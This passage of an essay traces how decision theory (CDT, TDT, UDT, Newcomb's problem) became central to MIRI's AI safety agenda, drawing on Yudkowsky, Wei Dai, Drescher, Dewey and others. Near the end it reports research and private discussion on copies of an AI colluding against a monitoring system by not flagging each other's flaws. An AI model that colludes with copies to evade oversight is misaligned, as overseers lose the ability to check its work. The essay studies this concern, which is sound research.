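CDT can also give people a reason to avoid information. In another of Yudkowsky's examples, the predictor waits in 10% of cases until the woman has chosen, then fills the closed box only if she took it alone. If she doesn't know which sort of case she is in, under CDT she should take only the closed box, because a 10% chance of causing a million to appear is worth far more than $1,000. If the predictor never errs, she always gets the million. Suppose a friend offers to tell her which case it is. The answer would lead her to take both boxes in nine cases out of ten, and the predictor would have foreseen it. Her average winnings would fall from $1,000,000 to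 $100,900, so she should pay her friend to keep quiet. Yudkowsky thought this a terrible sign in a theory of rational choice.

An agent can want to rewrite itself even if its decision theory isn't flawed. If a powerful being threatened to kill a woman's daughter unless she chose between boxes by alphabetical order, she would sensibly wish to be someone who chose that way. Yudkowsky therefore judged decision theories only on problems where the outcome depends on what the agent decides, not how it decides. He considered Newcomb's problem fair by this test because the predictor cares only which boxes people take. A defender of CDT can answer that the predictor acted before the person choosing had made a decision, so it must have been responding to what sort of person she was.

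By this standard TDT was not quite stable either. Before the toss in Nesov's puzzle, an agent that followed TDT would want to turn itself into one that would pay. A commenter on *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory* found another case, in which an agent has to submit a program to play the prisoner's dilemma against programs that follow TDT. Those programs assign a 50% probability to their opponent following CDT. Cooperating would earn them 5 half the time and 0 otherwise, an average of 2.5, and defecting would earn them 1, so they cooperate. The submitted program then earns 6 if it follows CDT and 5 if it follows TDT. Yudkowsky replied that the case was interesting but outside the class of problems he had designed TDT for.

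It is less obvious why an unstable decision theory would endanger people. LessWrong's *Reflective Decision Theory* gives the Institute's usual answer, that an AI needs a reflectively consistent theory to keep its friendly values as it modifies itself. But an AI that rewrites its decision rule to get more of what it wants has strong reason to keep wanting the same things. The danger must therefore come from mistakes in the rewriting or from flaws that the original rule prevents the AI from seeing.

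### Why an AI might not repair itself

In 2026 the LessWrong contributor Eli Tyre asked why the early Institute thought people had to get decision theory right in advance. The Institute's researchers expected the first self-improving AI to be full of flaws, which it would find and fix as it became more intelligent. If they could see that causal decision theory left an agent open to exploitation, the AI could presumably see it too, and fix its decision theory along with its other flaws.

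Yudkowsky had argued in 2018 that an agent following causal decision theory (CDT) could keep a weakness through every later rewrite of itself. His example was a game in which two agents divide $10. The first proposes a division, and if the second refuses it, neither gets anything. Suppose the second agent follows something like timeless or updateless decision theory (TDT or UDT) and predictably refuses any offer below $9.99. A CDT agent will offer $9.99, because keeping one cent is better than keeping nothing. It could build a successor that never gives in to such demands, but it expects the other agent to go on making them, since it thinks its choice of successor can't influence what the other has already decided. It therefore builds a successor that also gives in.

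On this account, an AI that starts with causal decision theory only partly repairs itself. In Newcomb's problem, its successor will take one box if the prediction is made after the rewrite, but will still take both if the prediction was made earlier. The theory an AI ends up with therefore depends on the one it started with.

Michael Cohen, who was arguing with Yudkowsky at the time, agreed with MIRI about most things but thought there was a better than 99% chance that a superintelligence with the right values and causal decision theory (CDT) would turn out well. He reasoned that if it was the first superintelligence, it would make sure nobody built a rival able to exploit it. Linda Linsefors asked how the other agent would know that its opponent descended from one that followed CDT. Wei Dai, defending a similar argument elsewhere, was thinking of AIs built by aliens, which the first superintelligence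 on Earth could not have prevented. He suggested that a sufficiently powerful AI might learn another's source code by simulating the universe up to the moment of its creation. This may be possible, but an institute with a handful of researchers would need a better reason to prioritize it over more immediate dangers.

By then Yudkowsky thought the first advanced AI should perform only a limited task, just enough to stop anyone else from building a dangerous one. He conceded that such an AI could plausibly use CDT, provided that it thought about a narrow range of things and could not freely rewrite itself. He still wanted its designers to understand the better theories, so that they would know which kinds of thinking to prevent. He compared them to programmers choosing a sorting algorithm, and said he would put more trust in someone who understood the more complicated algorithm and rejected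 it than in someone who had never understood it.

His other answer to Tyre's question was much older. In August 2009 Wei Dai suggested that it might be more important to find out how people solve philosophical problems than to solve this one, because an AI could otherwise be stuck with its makers' mistakes. Yudkowsky replied that the general problem was far harder, and that he distrusted anyone who claimed to have solved it while still confused about particular cases. He had once hoped to leave ethics to an AI in this way, and it hadn't worked. In 2012 he argued more fully that philosophical problems are hard because nobody knows what procedure would produce the right answer, and that anyone who did know would probably need very little computing power to find it. He asked readers to imagine someone who claimed to have written a program that would solve the problem of free will in a thousand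 years of computing time.

This is a better answer than the one about dividing $10, because it applies even if the AI never meets a rival. If designers can't tell good philosophy from bad, they can't check that they have built a machine that does it well. But this problem extends beyond decision theory. Wei Dai, who still prefers to let the AI do the philosophy, worries that it might do it badly in subtle ways. For instance, it might simulate another agent for so long that the other agent gains an incentive to commit to accepting only a bargain in its own favour. An AI with a finished decision theory from 2010 could make the same sort of mistake about any question its designers had overlooked.

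Forethought's *Can AI do philosophy?* describes two ways of proceeding without a finished theory. One is for human philosophers to judge the first AIs, and for the best of those AIs to judge the next generation. This works only if a judge can recognise ability greater than its own. The other, which Carl Shulman proposed, is to build several superintelligences that form their beliefs by different methods. People would find out which did best on questions with checkable answers, then ask that one about philosophy.

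Some of the replies to Tyre compared decision theories to values, arguing that intelligent minds need not converge on the same one and that an AI might therefore settle on a theory that people would reject. Another participant found this extremely unlikely and expected nearly all capable minds to fall into one class. Even if decision theories are like values, designers could try to build an AI that avoids acting on controversial theories and helps people think them through. The replies give good reasons to doubt that an AI would repair every flaw in its reasoning, but weaker reasons to think that people had to finish the theory before building an AI.

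### The search for a theory of good reasoning

Rob Bensinger, who worked at MIRI, wrote that MIRI studied decision theory mainly because CDT and EDT both give strange advice, which suggested that people had misunderstood something basic about how decisions work. Contrary to what much of this argument assumes, he said, the main reason had never been a fear that somebody would build CDT into an AI. He thought that an engineer who knew no probability theory might still build a machine that reasoned about probability, as evolution had done with people, but would be unable to predict which designs would be safe or find the cause when one failed.

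Nate Soares made the same point by comparison with rocket design, which involves very little work that resembles discovering the law of gravity but goes much better if somebody has discovered it. On this view, Newcomb's problem is like a measurement that an existing theory can't explain, and it hardly matters whether any AI will ever face the problem itself.

*Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2015) made the more specific claim that neither of the standard theories can describe an ideal procedure for real systems to approximate. Designers need such a description to judge whether a system's shortcuts are harmless. In CDT, the gap is in how to answer "what if" questions. A program choosing between turning left and turning right will do only one, but it must work out what would happen if it did the other. If it can already predict what its code will do, the easiest way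 to model a different action is to assume that its hardware has failed. It may then avoid a perfectly good road because it associates taking that road with a hardware failure.

This work is worth more if a short, general theory exists. In 2016 Yudkowsky wrote that the techniques people could use in a safe AI would probably have "very simple cores", which might take three paragraphs to explain and look obvious afterwards. His example was the theory of causal diagrams, whose central idea is simple even though the proofs about it are not. In the 1990s he had believed nearly the opposite and dismissed the search for elegant equations in AI. Christiano suspected that the details of good reasoning would turn out to be messy. If so, studying an ideal reasoner might reveal little about a real one.

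### MIRI's strategy in 2013

Early in 2013 the Institute turned from strategy and teaching to technical research, and later that year Muehlhauser and Yudkowsky defended the change to Karnofsky, Steinhardt and Amodei. Muehlhauser had several reasons, including the people technical work would attract. Yudkowsky argued more simply, in the transcript that Open Philanthropy published, that civilisation did not seem to be dealing with the problem, so MIRI should "just go do it". He had never had much hope of handing a list of safety results to a project run thirty years later by people unconcerned about safety. He wanted results for people who would take safety seriously from the beginning, whether or not they worked at MIRI.

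Yudkowsky also estimated that about 10% of the work would be finding the right rule for the AI to use in working out what to value. The other 90% would be building the rest of the AI so that the rule survived self-improvement.

Yudkowsky gave so much weight to whether an AI's values would survive its changes to itself because he thought it could correct its beliefs but not its values. If an AI comes to believe that things fall upwards, its predictions fail, and it either notices or stops working. If an error changes a tenth of its values, no failed prediction would reveal it. Such errors would also accumulate. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each rewrite has a one in 1,000 chance of damaging the AI's values. The chance that they are intact is about 37% after 1,000 rewrites and less than one in 20,000 after 10,000. If the chance of damage were one in a million per rewrite, they would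 survive 10,000 rewrites about 99% of the time. Yudkowsky therefore wanted something like mathematical proof for the parts of an AI that control how it changes itself.

Steinhardt was not convinced that AI researchers generally regarded an AI's reasoning about itself as an important problem, or that safety had to be part of the design from the start. He preferred statistical evidence that a complicated system would behave well. Yudkowsky answered that such evidence only covers conditions like those tested, and that becoming superintelligent would change the conditions completely. Amodei asked about a vision system that worked well but that nobody fully understood. He thought an AI containing such a system could probably understand the system's limitations and build similar ones, so he doubted that the AI would necessarily be dangerous. Tyre would later make much the same objection about decision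 theory.

Yudkowsky was mostly willing to accept a vision system of that sort, because its errors would be errors of belief. Muehlhauser then pointed out that an AI built with a fixed learning method that could not represent certain hypotheses could never discover that they were true, a case that fits neither category neatly. Yudkowsky agreed that a few exotic cases were like this. A decision theory might well be another, since the agent in his later example about $10 believes nothing false about the world but fails to count some consequences as its own.

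The conversation makes a fairly strong case for studying how an AI can safely rewrite itself, but a weaker one for studying the rivalry between CDT and EDT. One reply to Tyre connected the two by saying that the Institute wanted to describe an agent that is stable under self-modification and part of the world it reasons about, and that any such agent needs a decision theory. In *Understanding Trust*, Abram Demski continues this work by looking for designs that "tile", meaning that an agent would choose successors with the same properties as itself. He considers this worth doing as a precaution, even for systems that seem unable to modify themselves.

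### Dewey's objections

In 2017 Daniel Dewey of Open Philanthropy published his opinion of what MIRI then called "highly reliable agent design", which covered decision theory, reasoning about oneself, and uncertainty about mathematics. He had often left conversations with MIRI's staff unable to state their reasons crisply. The best case he could construct was that advanced AI will have huge effects and people may be unable to intervene once it is powerful enough. In this argument, designers who have no satisfying account of how an AI should reason will make many mistakes, and even small ones could be catastrophic, so MIRI should supply that account.

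Dewey agreed that CDT and AIXI were unsatisfying and that a bad enough mistake could cause a catastrophe. But he could find no example of anyone using a complete theory of ideal reasoning to fix or prevent a problem in a real AI system. He thought such theories would probably require too many resources to apply, or would describe machines very different from those people were building. He was also troubled that so few AI researchers had become enthusiastic about the work, when several had taken up MIRI's ideas about value specification. He therefore had about a 20% credence that the research would help significantly if it matured and little else was available. He then lowered this to 10%, because training AI to reason in ways that people approve of looked more promising.

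Dewey judged decision theory more favorably than the rest of the work he reviewed. He was fairly sure that MIRI had made a significant advance in the philosophy of decision-making. Few professional philosophers had taken it up, which he blamed on poor communication and social barriers. He did not explain the AI researchers' response in the same way, because their reviews had seemed thoughtful and accurate. A good contribution to philosophy may still do little for AI safety, and only a contribution to safety would justify decision theory's place on the Institute's agenda.

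Soares replied that MIRI did not expect an AI's code to be free of bugs. He was more worried about early choices that look minor but make a system very hard to correct later. In the early 1970s, for example, the designers of the programming language C decided to mark the end of a piece of text with a special character instead of recording its length. Programmers were still dealing with the resulting security holes decades later. Soares expected a better understanding of hypothetical reasoning to help with many failures at once, and did not expect each theoretical problem to correspond to one particular disaster.

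This reply makes the research harder to test. If each problem matched a predicted failure, observers could wait to see whether the failure occurred. General understanding has often been useful in science, but almost any abstract mathematics might contribute to it, so the argument cannot explain why MIRI picked these problems over others.

Rice and Manheim (2022), in *Arguments about Highly Reliable Agent Designs as a Useful Path*, found that people had been defending the research with four different arguments and often confusing them:

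- **Incidental usefulness.** The work teaches people something about AI safety, whether or not it deserves priority. Wei Dai argued this way when he said that decision theory could reveal how an AI with a flawed procedure might fail.
- **Removing confusion.** Nobody can make an AI safe while badly confused about what agents and decisions are. Yudkowsky, Soares, Bensinger and Demski all said something like this.
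- **Precise specification.** A sufficiently exact theory would let people build an agent whose reasoning they understood from the ground up. Demski thought this would eventually be possible.
- **Prediction.** An even stronger theory would let people predict roughly what any advanced AI will do, however its makers built it. The independent researcher John Wentworth was working towards this, but Rice and Manheim found nobody at MIRI who had defended it.

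The first argument is the easiest to defend, but it gives no reason to rank decision theory above anything else. The other three would justify giving it a high priority if they were correct, but each needs an additional assumption. The argument about removing confusion assumes that vague theoretical insights would still be useful in building a working machine, which the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah doubted. The last two also assume that an exact theory exists and that somebody will find it in time. Dewey's objections apply mostly to those two, but Bensinger and Soares were relying on the argument about confusion.

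*Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (2024) reports that MIRI moved away from agent foundations because it had become pessimistic about getting significant results soon enough. Wei Dai gave up decision theory partly because it might help people build powerful AI before they could make it safe. The Institute, by contrast, had told its visiting fellows that decision theory was one of the safe subjects to work on.

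### When each reason appeared

The reasons people give years after a decision may not be the ones that motivated it. The dates of these arguments help to distinguish the original reasons from later ones, though the Institute made more than one decision. Yudkowsky had worked out TDT by August 2009, the Institute was offering visiting fellows decision theory projects by the end of that year, and it made technical research its main focus in early 2013.

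| Reason | Dated statement | Before 2013? |
|---|---|---|
| A self-modifying AI needs a rule that it will not replace | Yudkowsky, 2009 and 2010 | Yes |
| Designers cannot trust an AI with philosophy they have not solved | Yudkowsky, 2009 and 2012 | Yes |
| The standard theories cannot serve as an ideal for real systems | Soares and Fallenstein, 2015 | No |
| Techniques for safe AI will have simple cores | Yudkowsky, 2016 | No |
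| The puzzles expose gaps in the theory of good reasoning | Bensinger, 2018 | No |
| The successors of an agent that follows CDT remain exploitable | Yudkowsky, 2018 | No |

All of these statements came after Yudkowsky decided to work on the subject, but he had connected Newcomb's problem with self-modification before his critics demanded a justification. When Wei Dai asked him in 2009 why he had not explained his theory sooner, he said he had been using it to test would-be AI researchers. He would describe Newcomb's problem, explain why the usual solution fails for a self-modifying AI, and ask them to solve this Friendly AI problem, which he knew was solvable. He also said he had been saving the idea for a doctoral thesis or some other publication. A hard, elegant problem that is known to be solvable is useful for recruiting and for building a reputation, regardless of its importance for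 safety.

Wei Dai had already raised the stability of an AI's highest goal on the SL4 mailing list in 2002. Yudkowsky discussed how an AI could keep its goal in 2004, when he thought this was the easiest of his three problems, at least in theory. Nine years later he put 90% of the work into making an AI's values survive its own improvements. Perhaps he had learned how difficult this was by attempting it. People also often think a problem more important the longer they have worked on it, and the documents don't rule out that explanation.

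Later explanations changed the emphasis. Bensinger wrote that MIRI had never mainly feared an AI with the wrong decision theory. This is hard to reconcile with the test Yudkowsky described in 2009, which was about a theory that fails in a self-modifying AI. Both can be true if the failure was interesting mainly as a sign of deeper confusion. But by the time Bensinger wrote, neural networks had made it much less likely that anyone would write a decision theory into an AI's code, while an argument about general understanding still applied.

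Reflective stability, the reason that stayed constant, is most compelling for someone who intends to build an AI that will rewrite itself without limit and permanently settle the future. Yudkowsky had planned to build such an AI, in one form or another, since before the Institute existed. A small flaw in its first version could be permanent, and it might one day bargain with other superintelligences. These concerns are much less urgent for a machine that has one limited task and is not free to modify itself, which is why Yudkowsky could accept CDT for such a machine in 2018. Wei Dai, who shared many of Yudkowsky's expectations, has nevertheless called the Institute's focus on decision theory a fluke.

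## Whether other founders would have chosen decision theory

In early 2026, after reading a new essay by Amodei, Wei Dai wrote that it looked like "such a fluke" that decision theory in general, and UDT in particular, had become a central concern in AI safety. The essay was probably *The Adolescence of Technology*, which Transformer's *Dario Amodei's warnings don't add up* describes as 20,000 words on whether humanity is mature enough for the power it is about to receive.

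Wei Dai argued that most possible histories contain nobody like Yudkowsky, and that in some of those that do, that person would not think decision theory central to AI safety or would not like UDT. Nobody can observe those histories, so he looked for places in this one where Yudkowsky has little influence. At companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI, he saw few signs that anyone connects decision theory with safety. Academic philosophers took up decision theory independently of Yudkowsky, but they show little interest in UDT.

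Someone could study these puzzles without arriving at UDT, or arrive at UDT without thinking it urgent for AI safety. Suppose, with invented numbers, that somebody in or near an early AI safety movement studies the puzzles in 95% of histories. In half of those, somebody reaches something like UDT, and in a tenth of that half, the movement puts the subject near the top of its agenda. The actual outcome then occurs in fewer than 5% of histories. Showing that many people would have thought about Newcomb's problem is therefore not enough to refute Wei Dai.

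### From copies to UDT

Wei Dai came to decision theory through anthropic reasoning, the subject of Bostrom's early work, and especially through the question of what people should believe if someone might have copied them. For example, if somebody tosses a fair coin while a man sleeps and copies him if it lands tails, the man can't tell when he wakes whether he has a copy. Philosophers disagree about whether he should then give tails a probability of 1/2 or 2/3.

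He can avoid deciding how likely he is to be one of two copies by choosing a policy for everyone who might be in his position. If the ticket costs p dollars, a policy of buying has an expected total value of 0.5 × (−p) + 0.5 × 2 × (1 − p), or 1 − 1.5p. If he cares about the total winnings of everyone who wakes, he should buy at any price below about 67 cents. If he cares about their average winnings, his limit is 50 cents.

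The *Timeline of Wei Dai publications* shows him working towards this approach for years. On everything-list he started threads called "no need for anthropic reasoning" in February 2001 and "a framework for multiverse decision theory" in August 2002. On 29 March 2006, three years before LessWrong opened, he sent the list a message about the proper behaviour of "a mathematical substructure". According to the *Timeline of decision theory*, he later called this message "a 2006 proto-UDT".

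Wei Dai was also writing about AI in those years, but he says he did not connect it with his ideas on decision theory until he saw Yudkowsky's hints on LessWrong. By then he had mostly given up on finding anyone who cared about those ideas. He had also never questioned the standard academic view that a rational person defects in a single prisoner's dilemma and takes both boxes in Newcomb's problem.

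This recollection comes some seventeen years later and may be a little too neat. In July 2008 he started two SL4 threads, "prove your source code" and "trade or merge?", whose titles suggest that he was already thinking about how AIs might deal with one another. But he could have done that without believing that AI safety required a new decision theory. The order of his later posts fits his account. His first LessWrong post, in April 2009, compared Newcomb's problem with the prisoner's dilemma, and he followed it in July with one on cooperation between AIs.

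### The theory that Yudkowsky withheld

By keeping TDT to himself, Yudkowsky accidentally tested how easily others would have found it. He used the problem to examine would-be researchers, and according to Wei Dai he also asked the Institute's own staff to work out what he had discovered. They knew that a solution existed and roughly where to look, but none of them got very close until Wei Dai published UDT.

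This is hard to reconcile with the idea that the answer is obvious. Yudkowsky had told Wei Dai that the rest would follow quickly for anyone who got the key insight. He also reported in *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory* that he had tried some of these problems on people in internet chat rooms, and that TDT explained most of their choices better than CDT or EDT did. If so, the intuitions behind TDT are common, but few people can turn them into a theory.

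The staff's failure is weaker evidence about whether they would have produced a theory of their own, because they had to guess what one man had in mind. Wei Dai recalls that they were thinking in various directions, and there were very few people on the staff.

Wei Dai wrote in *Towards a New Decision Theory* that he was publishing because Yudkowsky seemed unlikely to do so soon. A reader complained in the comments that people kept referring to timeless decision theory (TDT) as if they knew what it was, when there was nothing to read. Wei Dai had spent days polishing the post because he expected to have to defend it fiercely, and he was surprised when Yudkowsky congratulated him. Wei Dai then complained that an earlier explanation would have saved people a lot of guessing, and Yudkowsky published his list of TDT's ingredients six days after Wei Dai's post.

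Wei Dai's statements differ on how far UDT was an independent discovery. In 2026 he said it combined his guess at Yudkowsky's idea with some ideas of his own and other discussions on LessWrong, mainly Nesov's contributions. LessWrong's page on *Updateless Decision Theory* likewise calls it "something like a guess about TDT". But in August 2009 Dai told Yudkowsky that they had come upon the same idea from different directions, and that he had thought he might be offering a different solution. Dai got the idea from the physicist Max Tegmark's proposal that all mathematical structures exist. He reasoned that if they do, a choice can have only logical consequences.

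The earlier statement deserves more weight, and the 2006 message supports it. The hints can explain why Wei Dai connected his work with AI and with Newcomb's problem, but not why a UDT agent ignores what it has observed when choosing a policy, because TDT had no such feature. Yudkowsky acknowledged this, writing that Nesov and Wei Dai might have solved a problem that TDT had left open. Yudkowsky also started by modifying the causal approach, while Wei Dai stayed closer to the evidential one. As with Kuhn's discoverers of the conservation of energy, it is easy to exaggerate how much their findings had in common.

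### Drescher, Finney, Nesov and the philosophers

Gary Drescher, an AI researcher, offers the best independent evidence. MIT Press published his book *Good and Real* in May 2006, before Yudkowsky had published anything about TDT. Drescher wanted to reconcile a deterministic universe with meaningful choice, and he concluded that a rational agent takes one box in Newcomb's problem and can cooperate in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma. To explain this, he proposed that an agent may act for the sake of something its action does not cause. Some readers on LessWrong could not work out exactly what relation between the action and the goal he had in mind.

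Drescher joined the discussion soon after Yudkowsky published the ingredients of his timeless decision theory (TDT), and the next day he proposed a rival, metacircular decision theory. As Yudkowsky restated it in *Timeless Decision Theory and Meta-Circular Decision Theory*, the agent knows some facts about the universe and itself, draws inferences from them, and takes whichever action implies the facts it most prefers. Drescher later criticised TDT in *A problem with Timeless Decision Theory (TDT)* (2010), and according to Wei Dai, UDT never convinced him either. He later told a LessWrong contributor that he considered both of his own approaches inadequate and was starting again. His career is good evidence that a thoughtful person with no connection to the Institute could find these puzzles and reject the standard answers. It also suggests that such a person would not necessarily settle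 on UDT.

On 17 July 2002 Hal Finney, a programmer and cryptographer, sent everything-list some ideas that Wei Dai later described as "pretty close to some of the ideas behind TDT". Finney may well have reached them without Yudkowsky, but he was not a fully independent discoverer, because he was responding to a question that Wei Dai had posed. Wei Dai had started the thread, called "self-sampling assumption is incorrect", on 14 June.

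Nesov was even less independent of the others. He posted his coin-toss puzzle on LessWrong in March 2009, a month after the site opened, for readers who had come there largely because of Yudkowsky. His contribution shows that Yudkowsky's circle could produce ideas Yudkowsky had not had, but it is little evidence of what people would have thought if the circle had never formed.

The *Timeline of decision theory* also lists a less familiar case, a May 2007 blog post in which the philosopher Kenny Easwaran described discussions with Joshua Von Korff. Von Korff had devised a decision procedure that recommends taking one box in Newcomb's problem but still recommends smoking when a gene, rather than smoking, causes cancer. TDT gives the same answers. Easwaran did not make clear when Von Korff had devised the procedure or whether he ever wrote it up.

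Philosophers also reached parts of UDT. In 1994 David Gauthier recommended choosing a whole policy instead of judging each act separately. Frank Arntzenius, Adam Elga and John Hawthorne applied the idea to a problem with infinitely many decisions in 2004, and Christopher Meacham proposed a procedure similar to Wei Dai's in 2010. In 1997 the economists Michele Piccione and Ariel Rubinstein described an absent-minded driver who can't tell whether he has already passed an exit. The best plan before he sets out can differ from the choice that looks best when he reaches an exit.

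| Person | Date | What they proposed | Likely source of the question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Douglas Hofstadter | 1985 | Rational players in identical positions should expect to choose alike, and so cooperate | Game theory |
| David Gauthier | 1994 | Agents should choose policies | Academic philosophy |
| Hal Finney | 2002 | Something close to parts of TDT | Wei Dai's thread |
| Gary Drescher | 2006 | Agents should take one box and cooperate | His own work on determinism |
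| Joshua Von Korff | By 2007 | Agents should take one box and smoke | Unknown |
| Vladimir Nesov | 2009 | A puzzle in which paying seems right only before the coin toss | LessWrong |

The puzzles clearly did not depend on Yudkowsky. People working on game theory, free will and imperfect memory all encountered them, and the idea of choosing policies appeared more than once. Fewer people put all the ideas together. By 2009 philosophers had been arguing about Newcomb's problem for forty years, and a doctoral thesis by Marion Ledwig, which Yudkowsky recommended, had surveyed their attempts to solve it. Most of those who tried never reached anything like UDT, and a list of near-discoverers leaves them out.

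None of the work outside LessWrong seems to have treated these puzzles as a problem for AI safety. The independent cases therefore provide good evidence about whether people would have studied the puzzles, some evidence about whether they would have reached UDT, and almost no evidence that they would have made the puzzles a priority.

### What the companies and philosophers show

A participant in the 2026 discussion searched the companies' websites for the phrase "decision theory" and found nothing at OpenAI and one result at Anthropic, a paper on testing language models with questions written by other models. It included variations on Newcomb's problem because an AI that follows evidential decision theory might avoid pointing out flaws in a plan written by another copy of itself, which would undermine any safety system in which one copy checks another. The models tended to take one box.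 Even this paper had a connection to MIRI, since it cited earlier work by Evan Hubinger, who had been a researcher there.

A safety researcher replied that decision theory comes up fairly often in private conversations with safety staff at leading companies, again because copies of an AI might collude against a monitoring system. Wei Dai said this changed his picture a little, but that the concern sounded much more peripheral than Yudkowsky's. The researcher also observed that company staff who share his opinions about the risk from misaligned AI tend to share his opinions about decision theory, while others mostly haven't thought about it. This could mean that taking the risk seriously leads people to decision theory, or equally that the people who agree with him read the same websites.

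The companies are an imperfect comparison. Their researchers work on trained neural networks, and an institute founded in 2000 without Yudkowsky would have had no such systems to study. The companies also had some contact with his ideas. Amodei heard Yudkowsky defend MIRI's research in person in 2013, so Amodei may have later been silent on decision theory because he had considered it and judged other problems more pressing.

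Academic philosophers give a better idea of who would reach UDT, because they had studied the same puzzles for decades. Schwarz refereed a paper on functional decision theory, a successor to TDT that Yudkowsky and Soares presented in 2017. He recommended major revisions, but the paper had already been through one round and the editors rejected it. He published his report in *On Functional Decision Theory* to explain both why the theory has trouble attracting philosophers and why he thinks it is wrong. If Schwarz is right about both, a different founder who consulted philosophers would probably have heard good reasons to choose something else.

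Philosophers may also care less about UDT because they mostly ask which act is rational for a person already facing the boxes, whereas AI researchers ask what sort of agent to build. As a writer on the Effective Altruism Forum pointed out, it would rarely be rational to build an AI that takes both boxes, whichever theory is correct. A philosopher can therefore reject UDT as an account of rational action and still agree with much of what MIRI wanted from a machine.

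One participant claimed that philosophers employed by Anthropic or OpenAI are far more interested in updateless decision theory (UDT) than philosophers in general. His evidence was Joe Carlsmith, who wrote a long essay in 2021 defending the idea that people can in some sense control events they do not cause. He said this one example was enough, presumably because the companies employ so few philosophers. But Carlsmith's essay uses the name Omega for the predictor, as writers on LessWrong do, so it is weak evidence of what philosophers would have concluded without Yudkowsky. Carlsmith also thought it extremely unclear which earlier state of knowledge an agent should use to judge its policies, one of the main difficulties for UDT.

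### Whether any early advocate would have arrived there

The researcher who reported the private conversations doubted that the interest in decision theory was a fluke. He thought many of its questions become fairly obvious once people think about digital minds and simulations, so similar ideas would eventually have become popular among people like his colleagues. This is plausible given enough time, because a person who seriously imagines running a thousand copies of a program will sooner or later ask whether the copies should cooperate.

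But several people with the right interests did not quickly connect decision theory with AI. Wei Dai had worried about AI since 1994 and puzzled over copies since 1997, yet by his own account he needed hints in 2009. Hanson had written since the 1990s about an economy of copied human minds, but he analysed it using economics. Bostrom published a variation on Newcomb's problem in 2001, when he was already concerned about AI, but the debate between CDT and EDT never became central to his work on safety.

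Other participants argued that before language models, intelligence seemed likely to have a simple mathematical core, and that decision theory was an obvious place to look for it. One of them mentioned AIXI as a related attempt. AIXI is a useful test of this explanation because Hutter and Legg were looking for such a core, and the puzzle about cooperating with a copy hardly arises in the one they found. Their agent maximises expected reward, so it does rely on decision theory in the broad sense. A search for the foundations of intelligence would probably have led any founder to decision theory in this sense, but it did not lead Hutter and Legg to the rivalry between CDT and EDT.

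The most ambitious reply holds that selection made Yudkowsky's interest in decision theory inevitable, because the most insistent early advocate of AI safety would always be someone who liked it. In the commenter's words, "Eliezer exists in every timeline." On this view, people would try to prevent a disaster from machines that did not yet exist only if they believed they could do mathematics about them. Decision theory gave them a formal way to discuss such machines. It also encouraged them to imagine an AI as the sorcerer's apprentice's broom, very powerful from the start and disastrously literal, which made the danger vivid.

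Another founder could have chosen different mathematics, such as the study of how learning systems generalise or how to verify programs. Hibbard was quite insistent about the danger of AI, and he built his proposal on reinforcement learning. Decision theory did have some appeal, since anyone campaigning about AI in 2005 needed a way to reason about machines without examples to study, and the model of an ideal agent was available. But an advocate did not have to begin with the mathematics. Yudkowsky vowed to devote his life to superintelligence in 1996 and co-founded the Institute in 2000, when he still distrusted elegant equations for minds.

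### How the subject reached the top

Even if several people would have found something like UDT, it might have remained one proposal among many. Wei Dai thinks so, and he doubts that people would soon have regarded decision theory as central to AI safety. His standing in the field owes a great deal to the interest in decision theory that he calls a fluke, which would give him a motive to call it inevitable. His testimony is more credible because it goes against that motive.

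Some people who worked on decision theory later said similar things about themselves. Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, who used to work at MIRI, wrote in *The problem of graceful deference* (2025) that if asked in 2016 why he worked on decision theory, he would have said that it would show which agents are possible and so help people set an AI's values. He wished he had said that he was mainly following Yudkowsky, and that he also found the subject interesting and knew mathematics. He added that his 2016 explanation was also true. So when several such researchers ranked decision theory highly, their judgements were not independent, even if each could defend the ranking.

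Yudkowsky's ranking of the problems depended on a view that few others shared. In his exchange with Wei Dai in August 2009, he called metaethics, the study of what moral claims mean and what could make them true, "a solved problem". He also hoped that an AI could work out the details of human values by extrapolating people's wishes. As Wei Dai has since summarised this position, if metaethics is solved and the details of human values can be left for later, decision theory becomes the most important philosophical problem still open in AI safety. Most philosophers would dispute that metaethics was solved, and a founder who agreed with them might have put it first.

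An AI safety researcher objected to Wei Dai's summary, arguing that these subjects can't be separated so cleanly. Values matter because of what they do in an agent's mind, and decisions make sense only in relation to what the agent wants, so a proper theory of agents must cover both. This is a serious argument for including decision theory in any mathematical programme on AI safety, but it doesn't explain why a small institute gave so much attention to Newcomb's problem in particular, when the same theory would also have to cover beliefs and learning.

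Wei Dai himself would have set different priorities. He eventually moved most of his attention from decision theory to the broader question of how people solve philosophical problems, which he had raised with Yudkowsky in 2009. If he had founded the Institute, it might have had UDT several years earlier without making it the top priority.

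## Critics who trace the field to transhumanism and effective altruism

Yudkowsky, Hanson and Wei Dai ranked the problems of AI safety very differently, but all three, like Bostrom, had posted to the transhumanist Extropians mailing list. Many later recruits came from effective altruism. Several social scientists and philosophers think explanations of the field should start with these two movements. Two of the main accounts appeared in 2024 in a special issue of the journal *First Monday*.

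### A community observed from 2022

Shazeda Ahmed, who studies technology and society, and her colleagues wrote "Field-Building and the Epistemic Culture of AI Safety" for that issue. They describe AI safety as an epistemic community that sustains itself through web forums and career advice, forecasts of AI progress, research papers, and prize competitions. The paper begins with an imaginary student who gets reading, a career plan and an idea of good research from this one community. The student joins a campus group, reads *Superintelligence*, finds the forums and takes a job at a company that builds language models, then spends evenings reading safety papers posted to the same forums.

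Ahmed told Hendrix (2024), in *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power*, that the study began in 2022, when Sam Bankman-Fried was giving away money from his cryptocurrency business, FTX. In Overthink's *Episode 101*, she said her group first looked at his FTX Future Fund to find out who worked on AI safety. The people attracted to the field had mostly studied computing, engineering, statistics or mathematics, with some from philosophy and physics. They read blogs and a small canon of books, including *Superintelligence*, William MacAskill's books on effective altruism and Toby Ord's *The Precipice*. The oldest of these books dates from 2014, so the founders cannot have taken their agenda from them.

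Ahmed and her colleagues briefly describe the field's origins in the early 2000s, but the four sites they study are mostly present-day. Only the forums were already important in the 1990s, when they were mailing lists. Wei Dai, for example, came to decision theory without a career adviser, prize or grant.

A study that starts from a funder can also overstate how closely money and belief are connected. Ahmed noticed that some computer science professors used the Future Fund's money to take a term off teaching and thought of it as just another grant. She also met people wearing effective altruist merchandise who told her they liked the community but did not agree with all its ideas.

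The study mainly helps explain how newcomers come to notice a problem and give it the same priority as their colleagues do, but it explains little about how that priority first arose.

### The TESCREAL argument

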